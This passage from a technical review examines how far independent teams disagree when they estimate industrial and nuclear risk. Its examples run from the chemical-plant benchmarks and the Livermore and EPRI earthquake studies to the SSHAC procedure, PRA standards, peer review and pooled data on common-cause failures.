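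For example, Team 3 (the final report identifies the teams only by number) divided the accident at the truck's unloading arm into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves unexpectedly, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. General data existed only for the first cause, so the team used its own judgment for the other three, which accounted for most of its estimate. That estimate was 2.1 × 10⁻³ per year, 350 times as high as the next highest. It depended on the model's structure, the model's completeness and the team's judgment, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

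Lauridsen and colleagues call Team 3's estimate exceptionally pessimistic but don't show that it is wrong. Boring and colleagues point out that none of the chemical exercises compared its results with real data. Such a comparison might have been possible here. With ten deliveries a year, Team 3's estimate implies one failure in about 5,000 deliveries, while the lowest estimate implies one in 67 million. Records of 100,000 similar deliveries should show about 21 failures if Team 3's estimate is right, and would almost certainly show none if the lowest is right.

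Lauridsen and colleagues added their own category, "operational" uncertainty, for differences that come from analysts' choices, experience, national habits and limited time, even when the relevant knowledge exists. Teams' own error bands may not cover these differences. Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an early exercise on system reliability, each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of estimates across teams.

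### How far the gas spreads

Teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release, especially when the physics was poorly understood. If a ship's tank ruptures, liquid ammonia pours onto the water, where some dissolves and the rest evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. For calm, stable weather, their estimates of the distance at which the cloud's concentration would fall to 6,200 ppm ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Two teams gave exactly 10 kilometres for both 6,200 ppm and 1,000 ppm, which suggests that their calculations were capped at that distance and that the cloud might have spread further.

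For other accidents, teams interpreted the descriptions differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanishes and all its contents escape at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks but the surrounding concrete wall holds the liquid, so only vapor escapes through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof fails. The calculated distances ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres, but much of this spread arose because teams were modelling different accidents.

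The teams agreed more closely where they all used the same well-understood physics. For a short pipe connected to the refrigerated tank, they all calculated the flow with Bernoulli's equation, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, and their release rates differed by a factor of 2.3. For the long supply pipeline, where the usual models do not apply, their release rates differed by a factor of 11.

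The release rate is an input to the dispersion model. The rate may fall as a tank empties, while the model accepts only a constant rate. An analyst then has to choose between the average and the maximum, though some software makes this choice automatically. Analysts also have to decide whether the cloud is dense enough to stay close to the ground.

Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk. Because the lines on these maps are irregular, Lauridsen and colleagues calculated the radius of a circle with the same area:

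| Team | Radius at 10⁻⁵ per year | Radius at 10⁻⁶ per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m |
| 4 | 545 m | 820 m |
| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m |
| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m |

The largest radius at 10⁻⁵ is about ten times the smallest, so the area in which a planner might restrict building is 110 times as large. But three of the five teams nearly agree, and most of the range comes from the other two. At 10⁻⁶ the largest radius is only twice the smallest.

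These ratios are small compared with those for the frequencies because distance is a much less sensitive measure. If Team 1 had estimated every accident to be ten times as likely, its 10⁻⁵ line would have moved out to where it drew its 10⁻⁶ line, increasing the radius from 565 to 1,325 metres, a factor of 2.3. The same change would have increased Team 3's radius by only 28%. Teams can therefore draw similar maps even when their frequency estimates differ greatly.

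Individual risk doesn't take into account how many people live nearby, so analysts also use societal risk, the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 people affected, or from 20 to 200 without Team 3. The Dutch criterion allowed 10 at that frequency. All the teams that calculated societal risk found that the plant exceeded the limit, but the organizers had placed an unrealistically dense population close to it. With a realistic population, some teams might have approved the plant while others rejected it.

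Some countries base planning on the distance at which a gas cloud is dangerous, without considering how often the accident happens. This removes the disagreement about frequency but not about dispersion. For a ruptured pressurized tank, Team 5 would set a lethal zone of 570 metres and Team 3 would set one of 3,800 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues found that the choice of team could matter more than whether the planning system considered frequency.

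Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of failure data and dispersion models. They advised analysts to define accidents precisely and report their assumptions. The shorter ASSURANCE paper also called for standardized approaches and common failure data. The Netherlands later prescribed a single calculation method.

### Ten reviewers of one analysis

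Most regulators review an operator's analysis instead of making their own. The Joint Research Centre's third chemical exercise, BEQUAR, tested how consistently they do so. Ten experts acted as inspectors and reviewed the same analysis (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*). They came from nine countries, mostly new members of the European Union and candidates for membership.

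The analysis covered a Hungarian plant that made starch and alcohol from maize. The main hazards were a rail wagon with 54 tonnes of toxic sulphur dioxide and tanks of ethanol, which could burn or explode. The centre altered some of the data and, on paper, moved the plant to a densely populated area near an Italian city. Reviewers could add or remove accidents and change frequencies, the size and duration of releases, and dose-response data. The centre then put each reviewer's changes into the same software and recalculated the risk.

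The reviewers mostly accepted the method the operator's consultants had used to choose which parts of the plant to analyze. One reviewer objected that it ignored the possibility of one accident setting off another, and the reviewers also questioned why the consultants had left out a natural gas pipeline.

The reviewers' changes altered the risk estimates considerably. For the sulphur dioxide wagon, the estimates were generally higher than in the original analysis, and some accidents it had treated as negligible became significant. Reviewers tended to assign higher frequencies, but this had little effect except for the worst accident. The choice of dose-response model mattered much more. For the ethanol tanks, the changes often lowered the risk, which remained negligible.

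The original analysis assumed that staff would need 20 minutes to stop a leak, and the reviewers paid little attention to this assumption. When Fabbri and colleagues varied it, the result was more sensitive to it than to other assumptions that the reviewers had debated at length. The ammonia curve from the earlier example suggests why the time could matter, since if a 20-minute exposure kills 1% of people, an hour at the same concentration kills about 11%. Reviewers can agree on an input because none of them has thought hard about it.

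Fabbri and colleagues found that reviewers' opinions varied no less than in the earlier exercises, even though the reviewers all started from the same analysis and the earlier teams started from nothing. They attribute this mainly to the uncertainty inherent in risk analysis. The reviewers were also a very mixed group of officials and researchers, so differences in experience may explain some of the variation. The participants acknowledged that the authorities in their countries rarely had the tools or knowledge to check calculations of how a release would spread and whom it would harm. BEQUAR did not review the calculated damage at each distance because resources were limited.

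### Six computer codes for a radioactive release

Reactor analysts face many of the same questions when they extend a PRA beyond core damage to a Level 3 PRA, which starts from a release of radioactive material and calculates doses and harm to health. In late 2023, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began comparing the computer codes used for these calculations. Its nuclear safety committee endorsed the report in June 2026, and Dang and colleagues summarize the results.

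Six organizations from five countries took part, each with a different code. They modelled a deliberately simple case, a one-hour release of xenon, iodine and caesium from a stack on flat ground. The organizations calculated its effects at 14 distances, from 183 metres to 100 kilometres, in 12 kinds of weather. They didn't have to estimate how often the release would happen or how large it would be, so the exercise excluded two of the main sources of disagreement in ASSURANCE.

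The codes agreed well on how the material spread in unstable air, which mixes strongly up and down. They agreed less in stable air, where the result depends on how each code represents weak mixing. They also gave similar results for the two main ways people receive a dose. They differed more on long-term radiation from contaminated ground, because they model environmental changes over time differently. Doses from contaminated food varied most, since they depend on assumptions about the whole food chain. Estimates of health risk varied more than estimates of dispersion or dose, because they combine the differences from all the earlier steps with risk factors that differ between countries.

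The results also depended significantly on how participants interpreted the case and set up their codes, which engineers call the user effect. The organizations calculated the case three times and clarified the instructions between rounds, which reduced the user effect and brought the results closer together. Some of the original spread had therefore come from the users, though the smaller spread doesn't show that the results became more accurate. As with most of the methods at Halden, each code had only one user, so the exercise could not fully separate the remaining user effect from differences between the codes.

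## Does the spread show analyst error or honest uncertainty?

Clearer instructions brought the results of the six consequence codes closer together but did not make them agree. Such remaining differences could mean that the analyses are defective, since a sound calculation shouldn't depend on who does it, or that competent analysts reach different answers because nobody knows enough to settle the matter.

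After the ASSURANCE exercise on the ammonia plant, Lauridsen and colleagues wrote that risk analyses by different analysts in different European countries must be comparable and lead to similar results. This matters in practice because the choice of consultant could otherwise decide whether a plant is approved. Explaining the differences afterward only partly helps. Porthin and colleagues write that analysts can generally explain why organizations' models of digital systems differ, but that the differences still tend to undermine confidence in the models.

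*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) defends the other view for earthquakes. It describes epistemic uncertainty with a separate probability distribution, which risk analysts also call a "state-of-knowledge" distribution (the report cites Kaplan and Garrick, 1981, for the term). On this view, two analysts can interpret the same thin evidence differently and assign different probabilities to the same event without either making a mistake.

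A spread in estimates doesn't mean they are all equally good. Budnitz and colleagues wanted independent groups that used their method to get comparable results, meaning that the results overlap within the groups' broad uncertainty bands. This standard allows best estimates to differ, but only if each group states how far off its own estimate could be.

### Misunderstandings and defensible choices

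One way to separate error from honest uncertainty is to let the teams compare their analyses, correct whatever they misread and calculate again. If the spread shrinks, misunderstandings probably caused part of it. In ASSURANCE, agreeing on facts about the plant reduced the spread for most of the accidents, but a large disagreement remained.

A smaller spread is evidence of correction only if each team had a good reason for its change, as the DIGMAP teams did when they found a misread unit. But a team might also move toward the others just because it is uncomfortable being the outlier, which would shrink the spread without anyone learning anything about the plant. Organizers can guard against this by recording the reason for every change.

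The differences that remain should come from choices a competent analyst could defend. Lauridsen and colleagues traced the disagreement about a ruptured pressurized tank to teams using different data sources, using the same source differently, and interpreting the plant's data differently. Choosing one failure database over another is often defensible, but a mistake is more likely when teams interpret the same plant data differently.

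"Defensible" is a lenient standard, though, because an analyst can usually think of a justification afterward. Under a stricter standard, a choice would be defensible only if the other teams, after hearing the reasons, would give it some weight themselves. The DIGMAP teams' differing choices about whether the two protection subsystems share causes of failure would probably meet that standard. But the result depended heavily on that choice, and a client who had hired only one team might never have learned that there was a choice to make.

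### What an interval has to cover

Suppose one team estimates an accident frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, another estimates 10⁻³, and each claims to be right to within a factor of three. The first team's interval runs from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the second's from 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one team is wrong about the frequency and overconfident in its estimate.

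Teams rarely claim certainty, so suppose each interval is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, an interval of a factor of three either way corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 decades. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.29 × √2, or 0.41 decades. These teams are two decades apart, a factor of 100, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in a million times. Teams that share data should be even closer, because an error in the data moves both estimates in the same direction.

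For a gap of this size to occur one time in 20, each team's interval would have to extend a factor of about 15 above and below its estimate. If the disagreement reflects honest uncertainty, each team's interval should already be wide enough to account for it.

An outsider who gives $k$ teams equal weight can calculate how much uncertainty a single team's report would hide. With $\mu_i$ as the logarithm of team $i$'s estimate, $\bar\mu$ as the average of these logarithms and $\sigma_i$ as the team's stated standard deviation, the total variance is

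$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{k}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The left-hand sum is the uncertainty that the teams report, and the right-hand sum is their disagreement. For the two teams above, the values are 0.08 and 1, so more than 90% of the variance comes from disagreement, which can be seen only by comparing both teams' results.

Past exercises give little reason to trust teams' own uncertainty intervals. In one early exercise, the intervals were narrower than the spread between teams, and the human reliability exercise at Ispra did not include any. But wider intervals are not necessarily better. A range from 10⁻⁸ to 1 per year would cover every other team's estimate but be useless to the client.

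Agreement can also mislead, because it may reflect a shared convention. The DIGMAP teams' final estimates were close partly because they all used the same conservative grouping of components. Porthin and colleagues describe the software failure probabilities the teams settled on as illustrative, if not a consensus. Such a convention makes models easier to compare but doesn't reduce uncertainty, so a team that adopts one should not narrow its interval.

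### Two studies of earthquakes at eastern reactors

A dispute about earthquakes in the United States shows how hard it can be to tell error from uncertainty. A PRA that includes earthquakes requires an estimate of how often the ground at the plant will shake harder than a given level. Large earthquakes are very rare in the eastern United States, and scientists do not understand their causes well. A major one struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In the early 1980s the US Geological Survey reconsidered whether another could strike there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, and in 1982 it suggested that the NRC have the hazard at eastern sites evaluated.

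The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study every operating plant east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC also recommended that the industry do an independent study, so a group of utilities paid EPRI for one.

Both studies were seismic hazard analyses, which calculate the yearly frequency $\lambda(a)$ of shaking stronger than $a$. Budnitz and colleagues give the standard equation, which with $\Phi$ as before is

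$$\lambda(a)=\sum_s \nu_s\iint\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln a-g(m,r)}{\sigma}\right)\right]f_R(r\mid m)\,f_M(m)\,dr\,dm.$$

The analyst divides the region into source zones. Zone $s$ has $\nu_s$ earthquakes a year above a minimum magnitude, such as 5, and $f_M$ and $f_R$ are the distributions of their magnitudes $m$ and their distances $r$ from the site. The function $g$ predicts the logarithm of the shaking at the site, and $\sigma$ is the scatter around that prediction. The bracketed term is the chance that an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance shakes the site harder than $a$. If a zone has one such earthquake every 50 years and 1% of them shake the site harder than $a$, the zone contributes 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

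Experts had to supply most of these inputs, including the borders of the zones. The two studies consulted them differently, as Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, and Budnitz and colleagues describe:

| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for by | NRC | Utilities |
| Sites | 69 | 56 |
| Where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 individual experts | 6 teams of experts |
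| How strongly the ground shakes | 5 experts, each with several models | A weighted set of models chosen by the analysts |

Both studies had appeared in full by 1989. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, later reviewed the dispute and found that the studies ranked the sites in about the same order of hazard. But the mean frequencies for individual sites differed greatly, and Livermore's were consistently higher. Budnitz and colleagues report that the medians differed much less, although Livermore's median was still well above EPRI's at two of the three sites that the council plotted.

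### Why the averages diverged

Livermore compared the studies in 1987, using earlier results, and found three causes of their disagreement. The studies used different minimum earthquake magnitudes and different models of ground motion, and only Livermore had corrected for local conditions at each site.

The choice of minimum magnitude is partly a convention. Counting smaller earthquakes raises the estimated frequency of strong shaking, even if the two teams agree about every earthquake, because a small earthquake nearby can briefly shake the ground hard. The choice of ground motion model reflects a real scientific disagreement. But as the council pointed out, the comparison did not explain why competent analysts with much the same knowledge had chosen such different inputs.

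The means differed more than the medians because an average is very sensitive to its largest values. If four experts estimate a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and a fifth estimates 10⁻³, the median is 10⁻⁵ but the mean is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. A second study that consulted only experts like the first four would get the same median and a mean 21 times lower. Budnitz and colleagues warn that such a mean may not represent the field in anyone's view, even the fifth expert's.

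Livermore's fifth ground motion expert was of this kind. *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), by the US Department of Energy (DOE), which ran its own nuclear sites, examined his influence. It notes that Livermore had already recognized that his input could dominate the upper percentiles of the results. He changed his model when Livermore later asked its experts to revise their inputs. DOE compared preliminary revised results for its Savannah River Site with the original ones. A correction that left out his original input matched the revised mean better than one that included it, so DOE's working group decided to leave it out. This evidence came from a single site, and DOE expected his input to matter most at sites on rock.

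EPRI's analysts, by contrast, held a workshop and then selected just three models of how shaking weakens with distance. DOE thought EPRI might therefore have understated the uncertainty, and had less confidence in EPRI's results below about the 15th percentile and above about the 85th. If DOE was right, the gap arose partly because Livermore gave an extreme opinion full weight and partly because EPRI included too few opinions.

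### Asking the experts again

In 1992 and 1993, Livermore questioned its experts again. The original questionnaires had asked how often earthquakes of different sizes occur by using the Gutenberg-Richter relation,

$$\log_{10}N(m)=a-bm,$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ or more. (This $a$ is a constant, not the level of shaking.) Each expert gave values for $a$ and $b$, then an uncertainty for each. Sobel reports that this led to very large uncertainties about the rate of large earthquakes.

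For example, suppose an expert knows both $b$ and the logarithm of the rate at magnitude 4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the latter because such earthquakes are fairly common. Since $a$ equals that logarithm plus $4b$, its standard deviation is 0.41. The expert correctly reports 0.41 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, but the two errors are linked. If the estimate of $b$ is too high, the estimate of $a$ tends to be too high as well.

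An analyst who misses this link gets a standard deviation of 0.77 decades for the rate at magnitude 6.5, instead of 0.27. For a lognormal distribution with a fixed median, this makes the mean four times as high. The expert's best estimate hasn't changed, but the analyst has attributed more uncertainty to him than he had.

For the new round, Livermore's analysts interviewed each expert in person. They showed the experts the curves that their old answers implied, next to the earthquake record, and explained what had gone wrong. They then asked directly for a median and bounds on the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes. Every expert's uncertainty fell substantially at all magnitudes, but the preferred values hardly changed.

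The ground motion experts attended a workshop on the latest research. The analysts asked them to estimate the distribution of shaking at particular magnitudes and distances, such as magnitude 5 at 10 kilometers, rather than to supply models.

For a peak acceleration of 0.2 g (a fifth of gravity), the revised mean frequencies were 5 to 30 times lower than the originals. The new answers about earthquake rates lowered the mean by a factor of about 5, and the new answers about ground motion lowered it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. The National Research Council reported that the gap between the Livermore and EPRI means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors, and considered this satisfactory agreement. The largest remaining differences were at sites with few earthquakes and sites on soil.

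Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from errors in how the analysts questioned the experts, not from the geology. The council accepted Livermore's conclusion that the method of questioning was the underlying cause. Budnitz and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. Their caution seems justified for ground motion, where the new questions coincided with newer research and one influential expert's change of mind. The experts also knew that the analysts considered the old procedure faulty, which may have encouraged them to give narrower ranges.

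The revision did not remove the uncertainty within Livermore's own study. Sobel's results for the Arkansas plant, in exceedances per year, are typical of how wide the revised ranges could be:

| Peak acceleration | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile | 85th divided by 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 g | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 |
| 0.25 g | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 80 |
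| 0.5 g | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 180 |
| 1 g | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 800 |

These ranges cover only the middle 70% of the distribution, yet they span a factor of 50 or more. The mean is 4 to 10 times the median, so either one alone gives an incomplete picture. A second study could produce a median several times higher or lower without contradicting this one.

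### A procedure for collecting disagreement

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in early 1993. Robert Budnitz, who had served on Harold Lewis's review of WASH-1400, chaired the seven-member committee, which included George Apostolakis, an engineering professor. The sponsors originally wanted the committee to reconcile the two studies, but it decided that recommending a better method would be more useful than finding out which study was correct. The sponsors asked for a method clear enough that different organizations could apply it independently and get comparable results.

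The committee concluded that the differences between hazard studies came mainly from procedure. It said analysts should determine the range of technically supportable interpretations in the whole informed scientific community, and how much credibility each deserves. It did not expect experts to agree on a single correct interpretation. The goal is a distribution that represents the community's knowledge, including its disagreements.

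Budnitz and colleagues distinguish the roles an expert can play. A proponent argues for one hypothesis, while an evaluator weighs all of them, including other people's. A resource expert knows a particular set of data, such as a map of nearby faults. One person can take several roles in the same study, but an evaluator who keeps arguing for his own model causes problems. An integrator takes responsibility for the final distribution, so that the result is not just an average that no one is responsible for.

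The committee defined four levels of study, so that a sponsor can match the effort to how important and controversial an issue is:

| Level | How the analysts establish the community's range of views |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the literature and uses experience |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate |
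| 4 | A facilitator leads a panel of evaluators, who first give their own assessments and then estimate the community's |

At level 4, the facilitator has to check whether experts who seem to agree really do, since perhaps nobody has pressed them on the details, and whether apparent disagreements come only from using words differently. The facilitator therefore has the panel discuss data and models before numbers, and asks listeners to explain an argument back to the person who made it. After giving their answers, the experts see what these imply for the final hazard and can revise them. Livermore's original experts would probably have noticed the strange consequences of their values for $a$ and $b$ if they had been given this chance.

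The committee tried out parts of the process in workshops on ground motion. Experts disagreed when they had to name the one model they would use, but their weights were remarkably similar when they had to weight the whole range of models. This agreement is encouraging, but the experts had already discussed the models at length, so it does not show that a separate panel would have arrived at similar weights after its own discussion.

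### What to do with an outlier

The procedure does not automatically give each expert equal weight. Equal weights make sense if the experts are equally credible, depend equally on the same data and models, and form an unbiased sample of the community. Budnitz and colleagues explain how equal weighting can go wrong on a panel of $n$ experts in which one insists on a model that nobody else supports. If another $n-1$ experts joined and shared the views of the rest of the panel, the lone expert should have a weight of $1/(2n-1)$ instead of $1/n$. For a panel of five, that is about 11% instead of 20%.

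But even after this correction, a single high estimate can dominate the mean. In the earlier example, four experts put the frequency at 10⁻⁵ and the fifth put it at 10⁻³. Lowering the fifth expert's weight from 20% to 11% reduces the mean from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is still 12 times the others' estimate. Even with a weight of 1%, the mean would be about twice their estimate. Choosing between a weight of 10% and 1% for an unpopular view can therefore affect the mean more than any disagreement among the other experts, and there is rarely much evidence to guide that choice.

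Reducing an outlier's weight is also risky, because the outlier may be right. The committee meant the label "outlier" for experts whose views have little support in logic or data, not for everyone in a minority. That protects a well-argued minority view only if the facilitator and the rest of the panel recognize that it is well argued. The procedure can represent what the scientific community believes, but the whole community can be wrong.

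Others objected to combining opinions this way at all. One complaint, in a critique of the NRC's proposed siting rules held in the NRC's files, was that both the Livermore and EPRI studies had manipulated expert opinions statistically. SSHAC partly addresses this complaint by requiring the experts to discuss their evidence and making an integrator responsible for the result, but the final distribution still depends on weights that people assign by judgment.

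### Hazard estimates after SSHAC

When the committee published its guidance, nobody had carried out the full level 4 procedure. By 2009, USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* could draw on experience from studies at the two most demanding levels. NRC guidance issued about 15 years after the original report describes SSHAC as the framework for many hazard studies.

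The committee hoped that its method would keep a study's results stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. Such information did appear for the eastern United States. The NRC had set a reference probability of 10⁻⁵ per year for earthquake design at new plants, based on the median probability that shaking would exceed the design level at 29 existing sites. The NRC reports that preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 suggested the median for those sites had risen to 6 or 7 × 10⁻⁵, mainly because of new ground-motion models.

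So the earlier agreement between Livermore and EPRI didn't mean their estimates were final, though their intervals may still have been wide enough. In Livermore's revised results for the Arkansas plant, the 85th percentile is five to nine times the median for accelerations between 0.15 g and 0.5 g. If the other sites had similar ranges, an increase by a factor of six or seven would be near the 85th percentile, which is unlucky but doesn't clearly show that the intervals were too narrow. The increase at 29 sites also doesn't count as 29 separate misses, because the same ground motion models affect all of them.

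In 2012, after a four-year project, the NRC, DOE and EPRI released a joint model that replaced both the Livermore and EPRI models (Baindur 2012). The developers compared it with earlier models at seven test sites. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that they expected it to give a higher likelihood of a given level of shaking than the earlier models did.

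A joint model makes it easier for analysts to get consistent results, but two later studies that start from it may agree only because they share it. Testing the committee's criterion would require two groups to apply the procedure to the same site without seeing each other's work, and then a check of whether their intervals overlap. The 2012 project instead brought the sponsors of the rival studies together, so it produced one estimate rather than two that could be compared.

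## Did standards, peer review and shared data narrow the spread?

SSHAC wrote its procedure for earthquakes. For the rest of a reactor PRA, US regulators rely on a written standard and on reviews by outside analysts. Several countries also pool their records of common cause failures, and the Netherlands prescribes the whole calculation for chemical sites. Any of these measures could bring teams' estimates closer together, but there seems to be no published exercise in which independent teams assessed the same plant before and after a measure took effect. The evidence that these measures narrowed the spread is therefore only indirect.

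### The US standard

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a PRA standard in 2002. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to endorse the standard and an industry peer review process in a draft guide, which it announced in *Regulatory guides; issuance, availability, and withdrawal*. It issued the guide for trial use in February 2004 as *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results*.

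The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) is the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200. It endorses, with exceptions and clarifications, a 2009 standard that ASME and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) issued jointly. Plant owners don't have to follow the guide, but if they do, NRC staff can skip an in-depth review of the whole PRA and focus on its key assumptions and the problems that peer reviewers found.

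The ASME/ANS standard divides a PRA into elements such as initiating events, systems analysis and human reliability. Each element has high-level requirements, which state its objectives, and supporting requirements, which set the minimum needed to meet them. Analysts can meet these requirements to different degrees, called capability categories. The category depends on how detailed the model is, how much it uses the plant's own data instead of generic data, and how realistic it is. Category I is the minimum, and Category II corresponds to current good practice, which the NRC expects to be enough for most purposes. But an owner who wants to change how the plant inspects its pipes, for example, needs a model that includes pipe failures, which analysts normally leave out of a PRA.

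The standard specifies what a PRA must contain but largely leaves the methods to the analysts, so two teams can meet it with different models of operator error or common cause failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the human reliability model and the choice of data source among the issues without consensus. Teams must identify such choices and assess how they affect the results, which makes disagreements easier to trace even where it doesn't remove them.

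### What a reviewer can confirm

Analysts must define the boundary of each component, for example whether a diesel generator includes the circuit breaker that connects it to the plant. Suppose the records of the small plant from the earlier sections show 20 generator failures in 1,000 starts, 5 of them caused by the breaker. A team that counts the breaker as part of the generator should use a failure probability of 0.02. A team that models the breaker separately should use 0.015 for the generator and 0.005 for the breaker, which together give almost the same result.

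But a team that uses 0.02 and also adds a separate breaker has counted the breaker twice, and one that uses 0.015 with no breaker in its model has left it out. Their probabilities that both generators fail are 0.025² and 0.015², a factor of 2.8 apart. A reviewer can catch both mistakes by comparing the boundary in the model with the boundary in the data. Other parts of the same PRA are harder to confirm:

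| Statement in the PRA | What a reviewer can confirm | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Each generator includes its breaker | The model and the data use the same boundary | Little |
| Each generator fails in 2% of starts | The calculation from 20 failures in 1,000 starts | Whether past starts represent an emergency |
| A tenth of these failures have a shared cause | The source of the figure and the use of a recognized model | Whether the figure fits this plant |
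| The crew fails one time in ten | The team followed the steps of its chosen method | The probability itself |

A PRA can meet a requirement even if the team overlooked a few cases. For example, a requirement to define boundaries is not met if the team defined none, but it is met if the team defined most of them and the gaps are isolated mistakes. The team must still correct each gap or show that it is irrelevant to the decision.

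Suppose two teams define every boundary correctly. One assumes that 2% of generator failures have a shared cause and that the crew fails one time in 100. The other assumes 10% and one time in 10. Their estimates for the accident sequence are 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a factor of 26 apart. A reviewer might challenge some of these numbers, but both PRAs could meet the standard if the teams justified their choices.

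### Peer review and open findings

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wrote the peer-review guidance that the NRC endorses. Reviewers need experience doing the kind of analysis they review, and they should not assess their own work or their direct supervisors' work. They check whether the team chose suitable methods and applied them correctly, and examine its assumptions. Where the plant's layout matters, as it does for fires and floods, they walk through the plant to see whether the model matches it.

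Reviewers also check whether results are consistent with those for similar plants. This is a good way to find mistakes, and the DIGMAP teams found several by comparing their models. But the check could also encourage a team to change a result that is unusual but correct, which would narrow the spread and make the estimate worse.

Reviewers record their findings as "facts and observations". After correcting the PRA, the owner can ask independent assessors to confirm that a finding is closed. NRC staff may observe this assessment or audit its report, but the process is meant to save them from repeating the work in depth.

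The standard lets an owner use the PRA with findings still open, as long as the owner evaluates how each one affects the decision and documents the justification. But an owner can't use a newly developed method in a licensing application while a finding on it remains open, unless the NRC reviews the method.

Peer reviews may also depend on who does them. In the BEQUAR exercise, ten reviewers of the same chemical risk analysis disagreed about as much as teams that had started from scratch. US peer reviewers have a more detailed standard and more relevant experience, so they may be more consistent. Testing this would require two teams to review the same PRA independently.

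### Human reliability after the simulator studies

The simulator studies at Halden and in the United States showed the NRC that analysts needed better ways to describe how a crew might misunderstand an accident, and clearer rules for turning that description into a probability. The agency developed the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) to provide both. Analysts use it to assess how a crew might fail to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision, or coordinate with other teams. They choose from set lists of possible failures and of conditions that make those failures more likely.

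They then estimate two probabilities. $P_t$ is the chance that the crew runs out of time, and $P_c$ is the chance that it makes an error despite having enough time. The probability that the action fails is

$$P=1-(1-P_t)(1-P_c).$$

In the earlier example with 40 minutes to act, $P_t$ rises from 0.010 to 0.12 if the typical crew needs 20 minutes instead of 10. IDHEAS specifies which quantities a team has to estimate, but it can't determine how long the crew will take.

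The fixed lists in IDHEAS may help with one problem from the US simulator study, where analysts stretched a method's categories to cover difficulties it did not include. But THERP also came with detailed tables, and teams at Ispra chose different lines from them when analyzing the same event. Only a comparison of several teams using IDHEAS on the same events could show whether its lists make analysts' choices more consistent.

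### Pooling rare failures

Standards mostly change how analysts work, but shared data can also reduce what they don't know. The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) began in 1994 and now has nine member countries. Chatri and colleagues report that these countries operate 202 reactor units, about 48% of the world's total. A country can see the other members' records for a type of component only if it contributes its own complete records for the same period, however few failures it has had.

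By 2026 the database contained 2,197 events in which a shared cause damaged or disabled at least two components. In 173 of them, every component in the group failed. The counts below come from Chatri and colleagues. The 95% intervals assume a constant failure rate for each type of component. A group-year is one year of observing one set of similar components that do the same job.

| Component | Group-years | Failures of the whole group | Average interval | 95% interval |
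|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 7,259 | 36 | 202 years | 146 to 288 years |
| Centrifugal pumps | 40,242 | 48 | 838 years | 632 to 1,137 years |
| Batteries | 6,363 | 5 | 1,273 years | 545 to 3,920 years |
| Digital instrumentation and control | 59 | 5 | 12 years | 5 to 36 years |

A single plant would need centuries of records to estimate the rate for its diesel generators, while the pooled data narrow the estimate to a factor of two. The pooled rates are averages over groups of different sizes, so they don't apply directly to a plant with four generators, where the whole group should fail less often than in a plant with two. There are still too few recorded events involving digital equipment to estimate a useful rate, and the project's members plan to use them mainly for qualitative lessons.

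The records are also relevant to how analysts should group components. Chatri and colleagues report that human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects, are the main causes of complete failures. In the earlier example of four pumps from two manufacturers, treating the two makes as independent lowered the result by a factor of about 850. That assumption is probably too strong if the same staff maintain all four pumps with the same procedure.

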